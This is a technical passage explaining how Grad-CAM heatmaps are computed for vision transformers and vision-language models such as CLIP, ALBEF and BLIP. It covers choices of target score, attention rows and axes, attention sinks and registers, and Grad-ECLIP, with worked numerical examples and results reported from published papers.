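A classifier offers two obvious scores for a class $c$: the logit $Y^c$, which the original Grad-CAM uses, and the softmax probability $s^c$. The logit increases with anything that supports the class, even if it supports other classes just as much. The probability increases only when the class gains on its rivals. If $g^c$ is the gradient of $Y^c$ with respect to an attention weight, the gradient of the probability is

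$$\frac{\partial s^c}{\partial A}=s^c\Big(g^c-\sum_{c'}s^{c'}g^{c'}\Big),$$

where the sum runs over all classes, including $c$ itself. With only two classes, this is $s^c(1-s^c)$ times the difference between the two logits' gradients. After rescaling, the heatmap is then the same as for a plain difference of logits, the kind of contrast that Cui and colleagues used on the photograph labelled "kite".

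Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to "boat" and "water", and two patches have the same attention weight. At a patch showing the hull, the gradient is 4 for the boat logit and 1 for the water logit. At a patch of open water, the gradients are 2 and 3. A heatmap for the boat logit highlights both patches, with the hull twice as strong as the water. For the boat probability, the gradients are 0.25 × (4 − 1) = 0.75 at the hull and 0.25 × (2 − 3) = −0.25 at the water, so only the hull remains after negative values are clamped to zero.

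*CLIP is Also an Efficient Segmenter* (Lin et al., 2022) uses this competition in CLIP-ES, a method that outlines objects when the user knows which classes an image contains but not where they are. CLIP-ES compares the image with a list of class names, applies a softmax to the resulting logits and differentiates the probability of one class. The list also includes background categories, which compete with the object classes. CLIP-ES weights token features rather than attention maps, but an attention-map method could differentiate the same score.

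On the training images of PASCAL VOC 2012, a dataset with outlines for 20 object classes, heatmaps computed from the logit reached an mIoU of 49.4. Using probabilities over the 20 classes instead raised it to 53.3, and adding the background categories raised it to 58.6. Classes with a typical background had the largest published gains, including 22.8 points for boats, which the logit maps confused with water, and 13.7 points for trains, which they confused with railways. The background names improve only the probability maps, since the logit for "boat" doesn't depend on the other names in the list.

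That dependence on the list also makes probability maps harder to interpret. If the list contained both "boat" and "ship", most of the evidence for one would count equally for the other, and the subtraction would remove it. The heatmap for "boat" would then show only what separates the two words. Lin and colleagues put synonyms into a single prompt so that they don't compete. The wording of the prompt can also matter. Maps for "person" tended to cover only the face, perhaps because CLIP treats clothes as a separate category. Using "person with clothes, people, human" in the prompt raised the mIoU for that class from 43.6 to 51.6.

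The score also depends on the temperature $\tau$. CLIP-ES computes each logit by dividing a cosine similarity by $\tau$, according to *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2023). For a single logit, $\tau$ only rescales the heatmap. For a softmax probability over three or more classes, it also changes the relative weights of the non-target classes. If two of these have cosines of 0.28 and 0.25, the first gets about 20 times as much weight as the second with $\tau=0.01$, but only 1.35 times as much with $\tau=0.1$. Reproducing a published heatmap from a softmax score therefore requires the list of classes, the prompts and the temperature.

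The better score depends on what the map is for. The probability suits questions such as "why boat rather than water?" and gives cleaner outlines in CLIP-ES. The logit is safer for finding everything in the image that supports a class, including evidence that also supports other classes.

### Scores for image-text pairs

An ITC score works much like a class logit, with a caption in place of the class name. The text vector plays the same role as a classifier's weights, since it stays fixed while the program differentiates the score with respect to attention weights in the image encoder. This produces one heatmap for the whole caption. Replacing the caption with the single word "dog" produces a map for that word, but the new map explains the score for "dog" rather than how well the original caption matched the image.

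An ITM score comes from a classifier with two logits, $z_1$ for "match" and $z_0$ for "no match". This gives the user several possible targets: $z_1$ alone, the difference $d=z_1-z_0$, the matching probability $p$, or the training loss. For a pair labelled as a match, the loss is $L=-\log p$, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial A}=p(1-p)\frac{\partial d}{\partial A},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=-(1-p)\frac{\partial d}{\partial A}.$$

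The probability and the difference give the same heatmap after rescaling. The matching logit alone can give a different one, because a patch that raises both logits equally shows up in the heatmap even though it doesn't affect the decision. The difference is also numerically safer than the probability or the loss, because when the model is almost certain, $1-p$ is close to zero and rounding can erase their gradients.

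A more serious problem with the loss, as with the formula of Luo and colleagues, is that its gradient has the opposite sign from that of $d$ when the pair is labeled "match". Suppose that $p$ is 0.9, that two patches have equal attention weights, and that the gradients of $d$ are 3 at the first patch and −1 at the second. The gradients of the loss are then −0.3 and 0.1, so clamping leaves only the second patch, which counts against the match. If the pair is labeled "no match", however, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$, and its gradient has the same sign as that of $d$. A program that takes its labels from a training batch may therefore highlight evidence for a match in some pairs and evidence against it in others.

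Other papers also write "loss" when they mean the score. *GroundVLP* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the symbol $L_{itm}$ but defines it as the output of the matching classifier. *A Unified Understanding of Adversarial Vulnerability Regarding Unimodal Models and Vision-Language Pre-training* (2024) describes ALBEF's gradient as starting from a "loss value", but its formula multiplies the fused image-text vector by the classifier's weights for "match", which gives the matching logit. Anyone who implements these methods from the text alone could easily use the gradient of the loss, which has the opposite sign, and so clamp to zero the evidence for a match instead of the evidence against it.

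### Which rows have a gradient

In the last layer of a standard ViT, only the [CLS] row of the attention map has a nonzero gradient, because tokens exchange information for the last time in that layer's attention step. If patch 30 attends to patch 31 there, this affects only patch 30's final state, which the classifier does not use. The zero gradients in the patch rows result from the architecture and do not indicate that the patches were unimportant.

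In the second-to-last layer, the patches' rows have gradients because [CLS] attends to the patches in the final layer. Suppose that [CLS] gives patch 30 a weight of 0.2 in the final layer, and that the content of patch 31 would raise the score by 3 if it reached [CLS] in full. The gradient for the attention from patch 30 to patch 31 is then about 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. This estimate ignores the MLPs and the effect of patch 30's new content on the final layer's attention weights. A patch's row can be faint because the gradient depends on both what the patch collected and how much of it later reached [CLS].

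A patch's row in an earlier layer can help trace how context reached one location, such as which parts of a photograph informed the token at a bird's head. It summarizes a classification poorly because it shows what only one of the 197 tokens attended to. The [CLS] row is the default for a class score, and in the last layer it is the only row with a gradient. In earlier layers, the [CLS] row also misses the original source of information that reaches [CLS] through other patches. If patch 30 collects information about an object elsewhere in the image and [CLS] then attends to patch 30, the [CLS] row marks patch 30 and not the object.

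#### Models without a [CLS] token

Some transformers classify the average of their final patch tokens, so every row of the last attention map has a gradient, and the user can add up the rows. Suppose one unit of the first, second and third patches' values changes the score by 1, 2 and 3 respectively when it reaches every output token, and the patches attend to one another as follows.

| Query token | Attention to patch 1 | Attention to patch 2 | Attention to patch 3 |
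|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Patch 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Patch 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Because the model averages three tokens, the gradient for each attention weight is one third of the corresponding effect. Summing attention times gradient down each column gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.3), which shows which patches supplied the information. Summing along each row gives about (0.50, 0.53, 0.47), which shows where the information ended up. Both lists add up to 1.5 and fit the image grid, so a program that sums over the wrong axis produces a plausible picture without an error message. Only the column sums match the usual reading of a heatmap. They also favour patch 1, which gets the most attention from every query, even though its content has the smallest effect per unit of attention.

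A few models take their output from more than one special token. DeiT, a ViT variant, has a distillation token in addition to [CLS], and Wall and colleagues note that an adaptation of Grad-CAM may have to consider both.

The score can also be computed from different tokens. CLIP normally compares its ViT's [CLS] token with the text. Lin and colleagues used the average of the patch tokens instead, which raised the mIoU of the initial heatmaps from 43.8 to 58.6. After a refinement step, the mIoU was 62.4 with [CLS] and 70.8 with the average. They suggest that [CLS] concentrates on the patches that contribute most to its summary of the image, whereas an average weights all patches equally.

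This gain of almost 15 points is larger than the one from the softmax. But CLIP was trained to match captions with the [CLS] token, and its ordinary predictions still depend on that token. The averaged score is a different output, so its heatmap doesn't explain why CLIP scored one caption higher than another. That may not matter to someone who only needs an outline of the object.

#### Text queries in a fusion encoder

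Gradients vanish in the same way when the queries are words. In the last block of the fusion encoder, self-attention comes before cross-attention, so image information added to a word token by cross-attention can't reach the token used to compute the matching score, such as [CLS] in ALBEF. Only that token's row has a nonzero gradient in the last cross-attention layer.

The words still influence the score in that layer because self-attention has already brought information about them into the [CLS] token. This information shapes the token's query, and so which parts of the image it attends to. The final [CLS] row can highlight a dog because the caption contains "dog", even though the row for "dog" itself has no gradient.

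### ALBEF's two heatmaps

The ITC and ITM heatmaps that Li and colleagues computed for ALBEF show how the target score limits which rows of the attention map can be used. In the audit by Wall and colleagues, eight papers cite this method as the basis of their own heatmaps, more than cite any other adaptation of Grad-CAM.

For the ITC version, the program computes the image-caption similarity and then the gradients of this score with respect to the self-attention maps in the image encoder's last layer. It keeps the [CLS] row of each head, combines attention with gradients, and averages the 12 heads. The other rows would be useless because the image vector comes from [CLS] alone.

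For the ITM version, the program takes the gradients of the matching score with respect to the cross-attention maps in the third of the six fusion layers. It combines attention with gradients, then averages over all heads and all text tokens to get one value per patch. Word tokens can still pass image information to [CLS] in the three remaining layers, so their rows of the attention maps also have gradients. Li and colleagues chose this layer because it specializes in grounding, or linking words to image regions. In the last fusion layer, only the [CLS] row would have a nonzero gradient, so averaging over $M$ text tokens would give the [CLS] map divided by $M$.

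They tested both versions on RefCOCO+, a collection of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph, such as "man with head down". A separate detector supplied candidate boxes, and the heatmap ranked them. Before the test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ALBEF on the images and phrases without showing it any boxes, a setting known as weak supervision. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Heatmap | Validation | Test A (mostly people) | Test B (other objects) |
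|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF, ITC score | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
| ALBEF, ITM score | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |

The better of the two earlier methods in their comparison had reached 34.29, 36.91 and 33.56, so these were large gains in 2021, but they are now a historical baseline. Shen and colleagues report that GroundVLP, which can use ALBEF's heatmaps, beat the previous best zero-shot method (one not fine-tuned on the dataset) by about 28% on the test splits of RefCOCO and RefCOCO+. GroundVLP also used a stronger detector, and in the main experiments Shen and colleagues gave that detector the object's correct category, so the results don't measure an improvement in the heatmaps alone.

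The ITM version of ALBEF beats the ITC version by 6 to 7 points on every split. Li and colleagues attribute this to the fusion encoder modeling image-text interactions better, and show examples where its maps highlight details such as "larger" and "curled". That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the score, because the two versions also differ in encoder, layer, attention type and number of query tokens. An experiment using the ITM score with only the [CLS] row of the third fusion layer would at least separate the effect of the score and its encoder from that of averaging over words.

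Another caveat about the accuracies is that ALBEF had already seen the validation and test images, though not the boxes, during pre-training. Li and colleagues expect this to have little effect because these images are a very small part of the 14 million training images, but they left checking this for later.

Li and colleagues also compared heatmaps with human attention, using a version of ALBEF that answers questions about images. The record of human attention came from participants who revealed parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question about it. On 1,374 question-image pairs, the rank correlation between these records and Grad-CAM maps for the correct answer was 0.205. This is modest on a scale where 1 means identical rankings of the image regions, though Li and colleagues call it high. The maps were also computed for the answer that people gave, which needn't be the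 one the model preferred.

### Combining the words of a text

ALBEF's average treats every word alike. Tiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-and-Play VQA*, add up the rows instead. Their system uses BLIP to find the patches that matter for a question, describes those patches in captions, and passes the captions to a language model that answers the question without seeing the image. With $M$ text tokens and $H$ heads, the relevance of patch $i$ is

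$$\mathrm{rel}(i)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\Big(0,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sim}(v,t)}{\partial A^{(h)}_{ji}}\Big)A^{(h)}_{ji},$$

where $v$ is the image and $t$ the question. The function $\mathrm{sim}(v,t)$ is easy to mistake for an ITC score because Tiong and colleagues call it a similarity. It comes from the branch of BLIP in which text tokens attend to the image, so it is a matching score of the ITM kind. Wall and colleagues list the layer as unspecified, but the implementation details name the eighth cross-attention layer.

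After rescaling, summing over a question's words gives the same heatmap as averaging over them. The summed values aren't comparable between questions, because a longer text adds more terms. The formula has no explicit word weights, but a row with large gradients dominates the sum. In layers closer to the output, this row is more likely to belong to the token that produces the score.

Tiong and colleagues tested whether the heatmap helps a system answer questions. For each caption, their system randomly draws 20 patches, with probabilities proportional to their relevance, and describes only those patches. With 100 captions per question, accuracy on the VQAv2 benchmark was 62.1%, against 58.6% for captions of the whole image and 58.4% for captions of uniformly drawn patches. On two other question sets, OK-VQA and GQA, drawing patches by relevance beat uniform drawing by about 2 points. The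 comparison with uniform drawing is more informative because it shows that selecting patches at random, without regard to relevance, does not help as much. The experiment shows that the heatmap contains information about the question, but it does not show that summing over all words is the best way to extract it.

In GroundVLP, Shen and colleagues leave out words that are hard to see in an image, such as "and" in "black and white cat". They use a parser to keep nouns, proper nouns, adjectives, verbs and numerals, and average only the rows for those words. For an expression that refers to one object, they also keep the [CLS] row, as a general representation of the text. For a phrase within a longer sentence, they use only the phrase's own words. Earlier methods either used the [CLS] row alone or averaged the rows for all the words.

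A small example shows what this selection can and cannot fix. The text is "dog on white bed", and three patches show the dog, the bed and a wall. The first five rows of the table give made-up values for the product of attention and gradient, averaged over heads. The last three rows combine these values.

| Rows used | Dog patch | Bed patch | Wall patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
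| "dog" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| "on" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "white" | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "bed" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Average of all five | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Average without "on" | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| "dog", "white" and "bed", with "dog" counted three times | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Dropping "on" makes the wall fainter in the heatmap, but the peak stays on the bed because two of the three remaining words describe the bed. That is reasonable for a heatmap of the whole text, but wrong for finding the object the expression refers to, which is the dog. Counting "dog" three times moves the peak to the dog.

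GroundVLP can tolerate a peak on the bed because it identifies the main object's category separately. If the user doesn't supply a category, a parser extracts one from the expression. For "a red and white checkered table with two wooden chairs", it picks "table". The detector then proposes only boxes of that category, so the bed wouldn't be a candidate even if it took most of the heat. GroundVLP adds up the heat inside each box, multiplies the total by the detector's confidence and divides it by a power of the box's area, so that large boxes don't automatically score highest.

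Wang, Ni and colleagues (2025) emphasize the main word in the heatmap itself. Their method, IteRPrimE, outlines the object an expression refers to. It adds two steps to Grad-CAM, which the paper's title calls "iterative Grad-CAM refinement" and "primary word emphasis". Wall and colleagues class it with ALBEF and Plug-and-Play VQA as a cross-attention method. Giving one word more weight makes sense when the text refers to a single object, as in the last row of the table. If the text describes a whole scene, this would hide part of what the model matched.

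Instead of weighting rows, a user can shorten the text. Wall and colleagues describe a method by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) that finds camouflaged objects by giving the model only a noun, then averaging the gradient-weighted cross-attention. This prevents other words from competing with the noun, but it also removes details that could distinguish similar objects. If a photograph contains two dogs and only one is on a bed, nothing in the text "dog" would make the heatmap favor that one.

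### One heatmap per word

Words do not need to be combined when the user wants to see them separately. Wall and colleagues drew one map for each text token in each cross-attention layer of a BLIP model fine-tuned on COCO, using the matching logit as the score. They used pooled head weighting with the chosen text token as the query token, so each head's weight comes from that token's own row. Plug-and-Play VQA uses entrywise weighting instead.

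The maps differed from word to word. Intermediate layers tended to give the most localized maps, while maps from later layers could become diffuse, or vanish for every text token except [CLS] as those tokens' gradients approached zero.

For a caption such as "a dog on a white bed", the row for "dog" shows which parts of the image the token at that position attended to, weighted by how much that attention affected the match score. By the middle of the network, self-attention has mixed information from neighbouring words into the token, so some heat on the bed in the map for "dog" could reflect the relation between the two objects rather than a mistake. A map for "white" that covers the bed doesn't prove that the model recognized the colour, since the location may have come from the token for "bed". If the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, each piece has its own row, and the user has to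 decide whether to combine them.

Rescaling can disguise a vanished gradient. Many programs divide each heatmap by its maximum, so a map whose largest value is one billionth can look as strong as any other. The displayed heatmap may then be mostly rounding error. Printing each word's maximum before rescaling reveals the problem. The maxima also help in comparing words. If the map for "dog" peaks at 0.4 and the map for "on" peaks at 0.001, showing them at equal brightness is misleading.

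#### Borrowing head weights from [CLS]

To get word maps from late layers despite the missing gradients, Wall and colleagues describe a hybrid. It takes the head weights from the text's [CLS] row but displays the attention of text token $j$ to the $N$ image patches:

$$\hat w_h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(h)}_{\mathrm{CLS},i}},\qquad \hat L_{j,i}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \hat w_h A^{(h)}_{ji}\Big).$$

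Suppose the last cross-attention layer has two heads, whose [CLS] gradients average to 2 and −0.5. The token "dog" attends to three patches with weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in the first head and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) in the second. The sum of these attention weights, each multiplied by its head's average gradient, is (1.35, 0.25, −0.1), so the hybrid map peaks on patch 1.

If only the first head's attention for "dog" changes to (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the weighted sum becomes (0.15, 0.25, 1.1) and the peak moves to patch 3. The matching score stays the same, because the last layer's update to "dog" cannot reach [CLS]. The hybrid map can therefore change substantially without any change in the output it is meant to explain.

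The hybrid does show where a word attends within heads that are useful to [CLS]. This may reveal a sensible link between the word and an object, and can help locate the object. But a head that helps [CLS] doesn't necessarily treat "dog" the same way, since the two tokens have different queries. The head weights also have the weaknesses of pooling, including dependence on where the network stores its biases.

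In earlier layers, a word's row has its own gradients, and these are the better choice for explaining the score. In the last layer, only the [CLS] row can explain the score, and that row represents the whole caption. To test whether "dog" mattered for the match, the user can replace it with "cat" and compare the two matching scores. This comparison includes every way the word affects the score, but it doesn't show where in the image the model found the evidence.

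## Choosing the key tokens and turning them into an image

A row of an attention map has one entry for every key token, but only some of these tokens correspond to a location in the image. The key-token set $\mathcal{K}$ for a heatmap therefore normally contains only the patch tokens. [CLS] has no location, and neither do DeiT's distillation token, the padding tokens that bring sequences in a batch to equal length, or register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that some newer models add to the input.

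The code that drops these columns has to match the model. A base-sized DeiT has 198 tokens: [CLS], the distillation token and 196 patches. If code written for an ordinary ViT drops only the first token, 197 values remain, and reshaping them into a 14 × 14 grid fails with an error. Keeping tokens 2 to 197 gives 196 values, which reshape without an error, but the distillation token fills the top left cell, each remaining patch moves one cell along, and the last patch is left out.

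A program may also pad the image itself, adding grey bars to make a photograph square. Patches in the bars have cells in the grid, so the program should reshape first and crop the bars afterwards.

After the extra columns are removed, each head's row no longer sums to one. Rescaling the rows to sum to one would change how much each head contributes relative to the others. A head that gives [CLS] a weight of 0.9 has only 0.1 left for the patches, so rescaling would make its patch weights ten times larger. It is safer not to rescale until the heads have been combined.

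### Dropping a column before or after pooling

With pooled head weighting, it matters whether the program drops [CLS] before or after averaging the gradients. Here are two heads with one [CLS] column and three patches:

| | [CLS] | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Head 1, gradient | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
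| Head 2, gradient | −6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the program drops the [CLS] column before averaging, the head weights are 1 and 2, and the heatmap is (0.7, 0.6, 1.1), with its peak at patch 3. If it averages over all four columns and then drops [CLS], the head weights are 3 and 0, and the heatmap is (1.5, 0.6, 0.3), with its peak at patch 1.

Wall and colleagues' formulas drop [CLS] before computing the head weights, for both self-attention and cross-attention. This is the better default because otherwise [CLS] would affect how much each head contributes to the heatmap, even though the heatmap doesn't show that token. Entrywise weighting avoids the problem because it multiplies each attention weight only by its own gradient.

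### The two image axes of a self-attention map

In cross-attention from text to image, only the columns correspond to patches. In a ViT's self-attention map, both the rows and the columns do, so either a row or a column can be turned into an image. The row for a given query token shows which patches it attends to, while the column for that token as a key shows which patches attend to it. For example, the row for a patch on a bird's head might highlight the rest of the bird.

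The general formulas in the audit by Wall and colleagues seem to mix these two pictures. One formula keeps the [CLS] row of each head and the patch columns, which gives a map of what [CLS] reads. The formulas for the weights and the final sum, applied literally to an attention map, are

$$\alpha_{h,k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(h)}_{ik}},\qquad L_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h\sum_k\alpha_{h,k}A^{(h)}_{ik}\Big),$$

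with $i$ running over the $N$ patches. The first formula averages over rows and gives every column its own weight. The second adds up the columns, so the index that remains, $i$, is the query. The result shows how strongly each patch reads from columns with a high average gradient.

The difference can move the peak. Suppose a single head has the following attention map, and the column weights $\alpha_{h,k}$ are 0 for [CLS], 1 for patch 1 and 0 for patch 2.

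| Query token | Attention to [CLS] | Attention to patch 1 | Attention to patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Patch 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The literal formulas give patch 1 a heat of 0.2 and patch 2 a heat of 0.8, because patch 2 attends to patch 1. The [CLS] row, multiplied by any positive head weight, peaks at patch 1 instead. In the last layer of a standard ViT, the literal formulas would produce a blank map, because the patches' rows have no gradient there.

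This is probably because Wall and colleagues use the same formulas for attention maps and head outputs. In a head output, the second index is a feature, so summing over it is correct. In the text, they describe each head as a channel and keep only the attention from [CLS] to the patches, which corresponds to pooled head weighting. For cross-attention, they use separate formulas that fix the text token and leave the image tokens to form the image.

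The user can check that a program keeps the right axis by giving the heatmap code an artificial attention map in which [CLS] attends only to patch 30 and all other rows are uniform, and setting every gradient to one. The heatmap should show a single bright cell in the third row and second column.

### Attention sinks and registers

Sometimes a column is bright in almost every row. If its token receives this attention despite carrying little information about its own part of the image, the token is an attention sink. In a heatmap, a sink typically appears as one very bright cell in an empty area such as sky or a plain wall.

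*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traced such spots to patch tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). The work was mainly on DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels. In its largest version, about 2.4% of the patch tokens had a norm above 150, while most stayed below 100. The high-norm tokens tended to be in patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

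Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models on single tokens to find out what the tokens contained. These models predicted a patch's position correctly 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were better for classifying the whole image, with 69.0% accuracy against 65.8% on ImageNet and 79.1% against 17.1% on a set of aircraft types. They concluded that the vision transformer reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image. They therefore trained models with extra register tokens that could store this information instead, and discarded the registers at the output. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from the attention maps.

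Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps. They also found high-norm tokens in small models, though Darcet and colleagues had not seen them in small DINOv2 models. More important for heatmaps, a patch can dominate the attention map without having a high norm, as happened in the large version of DINOv2. A filter based on token norms can therefore miss a sink, whereas averaging each column of the attention matrix over its rows directly measures how much attention a token receives.

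The model also needs its sinks or a substitute for them. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer cause the high-norm patches in OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. When they set a small group of such neurons to zero, zero-shot ImageNet accuracy fell by about 20%. When they instead moved the neurons' activity to an extra, untrained token, accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

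Moving the activity also improved how well OpenCLIP's raw attention maps matched human outlines by mIoU, which rose from 34.7 to 40.0, but pixel accuracy fell from 76.0% to 74.2%. For DINOv2, the map from the model trained with registers had a lower mIoU than the original model's (33.9 against 38.3) but a higher pixel accuracy. A cleaner-looking map therefore doesn't necessarily match the object better on every measure.

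#### Two kinds of sink

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) showed that two mechanisms can produce the same bright column. A null sink has a value vector close to zero. Because the softmax forces every row to sum to one, a head can't set all its attention weights to zero, but it can leave the residual stream almost unchanged by putting its attention on such a token. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary size, so the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. Both occur in DINOv2, with null sinks mostly in early and middle layers and broadcast sinks mostly in deeper ones.

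They tested this by intervening in the model. Setting a null sink's value to zero hardly changed the final patch tokens, but removing the attention to it changed them much more, presumably because the attention then went to tokens with ordinary values. For broadcast sinks, both interventions had a large effect. Replacing a broadcast sink's value with that of a sink from another image did much less damage than inserting an ordinary value, so these heads seem to pass on largely the same content for every image.

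That last result is compatible with the finding that high-norm tokens contain information about the whole image. The linear models of Darcet and colleagues took the whole token as input, whereas a head passes on only the part that its value matrix selects. A particular head can therefore extract something close to a constant from a token that holds a good summary of the image.

Entrywise weighting of attention by gradients removes most of a null sink's heat, because its gradient is near zero, but pooled head weighting leaves the sink bright. A broadcast sink can stay bright under either weighting.

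Even a null sink can affect the score by keeping attention away from other tokens. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to a sink whose value is zero, and 0.1 to a patch whose gradient is 5. Attention times gradient is 0 for the sink and 0.5 for the patch, so a heatmap of these products can't show the sink's effect. But the derivative of the score with respect to the sink's dot product before the softmax is $0.9\times(0-0.5)=-0.45$, so raising that dot product would draw attention from the patch and lower the score.

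#### When to remove a sink

Programs commonly use min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. For example, four patches might have weighted scores (attention times gradient) of (0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04), where the first patch is a sink in an empty sky. Scaling gives about (1, 0.08, 0.03, 0), so the image shows one bright cell and little else. Without the sink, the other three patches scale to (1, 0.33, 0), and their pattern is clear.

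The second picture is more useful for finding an object. But it shows patches that together hold only 20% of the heat, and a viewer can't tell from the picture that the other 80% is missing.

Removing the sink is justified for outlining objects, whichever kind it is, because its heat doesn't describe the place where it appears. Jiang and colleagues showed that little of a patch's own content remains once it becomes a sink. They moved the high-norm activity onto patches containing misleading text, such as the name of another object written across the one in the photograph. This reduced the share of cases in which the text fooled CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5%.

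Removing a null sink from a pooled map is also justified, since its brightness comes from attention that delivered almost nothing. But when the map is meant to explain a score, a large entrywise product on a sink is part of the estimate, because the model uses the information stored there even though the location has no meaning. The honest solution is to leave the cell out of the picture but state its share, as in "80% of this layer's heat falls on one background patch".

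The same applies to registers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes them as relocating the sink effect, and Fesser and colleagues found both null and broadcast sinks among the registers of DINOv2. Programs routinely drop the register columns, which removes the heat on them even if nobody chose to remove a sink. The total heat on all dropped columns shows how much of the estimate is missing from the image.

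Other changes to the architecture also affect which sinks appear. Fesser and colleagues trained a large ViT with gating, which lets a head switch off its own output. Null sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Entrywise weighting would help less with such a model, because it suppresses only null sinks. In models that generate text, removing a sink among the image tokens may shift the attention it received to a text token, as *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports.

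The user should check that the bright patch is a sink before removing it, because an object that fills one patch can also dominate the [CLS] row. A sink's column is bright for most queries, including distant ones, and usually stays bright when the user explains a different class.

### Replacing the attention weights

Removing one cell doesn't help if the softmax has pushed nearly all the other patches to zero as well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, describe the self-attention of CLIP as "extremely sparse" and propose a different spatial weight. Their heatmap for an image-text similarity $S$ is

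$$H_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lambda_i\sum_c\frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}\,v_{ic}\Big),$$

where $o$ is the attention output for [CLS] in the last layer, $v_i$ is the value of patch $i$, and $c$ runs over the features. The sum over $c$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention weight, the $G_{qi}$ of entrywise weighting. If $\lambda_i$ were the softmax attention, Grad-ECLIP would therefore be clamped entrywise weighting. Zhao and colleagues tried that version and found that its maps looked the same as raw attention, because the few large weights outweighed the differences in the gradients.

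Instead of softmax attention weights, Grad-ECLIP uses the dot products between the [CLS] query and the patch keys, min-max scaled. For example, scaled dot products of 8, 5, 4 and 2 give softmax weights of about 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.002, but min-max values of 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0. If the gradients are 0.5, 2, 1 and 1, multiplying them by the softmax weights gives patch 1 the most heat (0.47, against 0.09 for patch 2), while multiplying them by the min-max values gives patch 2 the most (1.0, against 0.5 for patch 1).

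Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. In the deletion test, they removed pixels in 100 steps, hottest first, with each step covering 0.5% of the image, and averaged CLIP's accuracy over the steps. A good heatmap gives a low average. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order, so a high average is better. On a separate set of 12,419 images with outlined objects, they counted how often the hottest point lay inside the object.

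| Heatmap for CLIP | Deletion | Insertion | Insertion minus deletion | Hottest point in object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.383 | 0.249 | −0.134 | 12.2% |
| Rollout (combines attention maps across layers) | 0.408 | 0.280 | −0.128 | 13.8% |
| GAE (adds gradients to such a combination) | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.025 | 47.1% |
| Grad-ECLIP with all $\lambda_i=1$ | 0.254 | 0.372 | 0.118 | 83.6% |
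| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.137 | 89.0% |

Raw attention peaked outside the object in almost nine out of ten images. This would be expected if sinks in the background attract most of the attention, but Zhao and colleagues did not check whether this was the cause.

The fourth row is the most surprising because, with every $\lambda_i$ set to 1, the heatmap contains only the clamped gradients and no attention weights, yet it still clearly beats the three attention-based methods. Adding the new spatial weight improves the ImageNet results only slightly, but it matters more for full captions. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with MSCOCO captions and measured how often CLIP found the right caption for an image, insertion minus deletion was 0.051 for Grad-ECLIP, −0.009 for Grad-ECLIP without the spatial weight, and 0.012 for GAE.

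These results don't establish how well attention-map Grad-CAM works for CLIP. The row labelled Grad-CAM in the comparison uses patch-token features from the second-to-last layer rather than attention maps. Clamped entrywise weighting of the last layer appears only in example pictures, without scores.

Grad-ECLIP also differs from the model it explains. In CLIP, patch $i$ contributes $A_iv_i$ to a head's output, and Grad-ECLIP replaces $A_i$ with a larger number for most patches. In the example above, its map peaks at a patch that received only 5% of the attention. The patch with the lowest dot product gets a value of zero, however large its gradient. Zhao and colleagues also compute the last attention step with a single head, although CLIP uses several, because the maps from several heads highlighted the surroundings as well as the object. If CLIP uses those surroundings, the single-head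 map omits some of the evidence behind its score. Grad-ECLIP is a strong choice for finding the regions that matter to CLIP's score, but its values don't estimate how much each patch contributed in the last layer.

### From patch values to a picture

The program reshapes the selected values into the patch grid in raster order. For a rectangular image, the reshape must list the number of rows before the number of columns. With 16-pixel patches, an image 224 pixels high and 448 wide has 14 rows of 28 patches, and reshaping the 392 values into 28 rows of 14 scrambles the map without raising an error. The grid covers only the image the model received. If preprocessing cropped the photograph to its central square, the heatmap should be overlaid on that square, because stretching it over the full photograph would highlight the wrong places.

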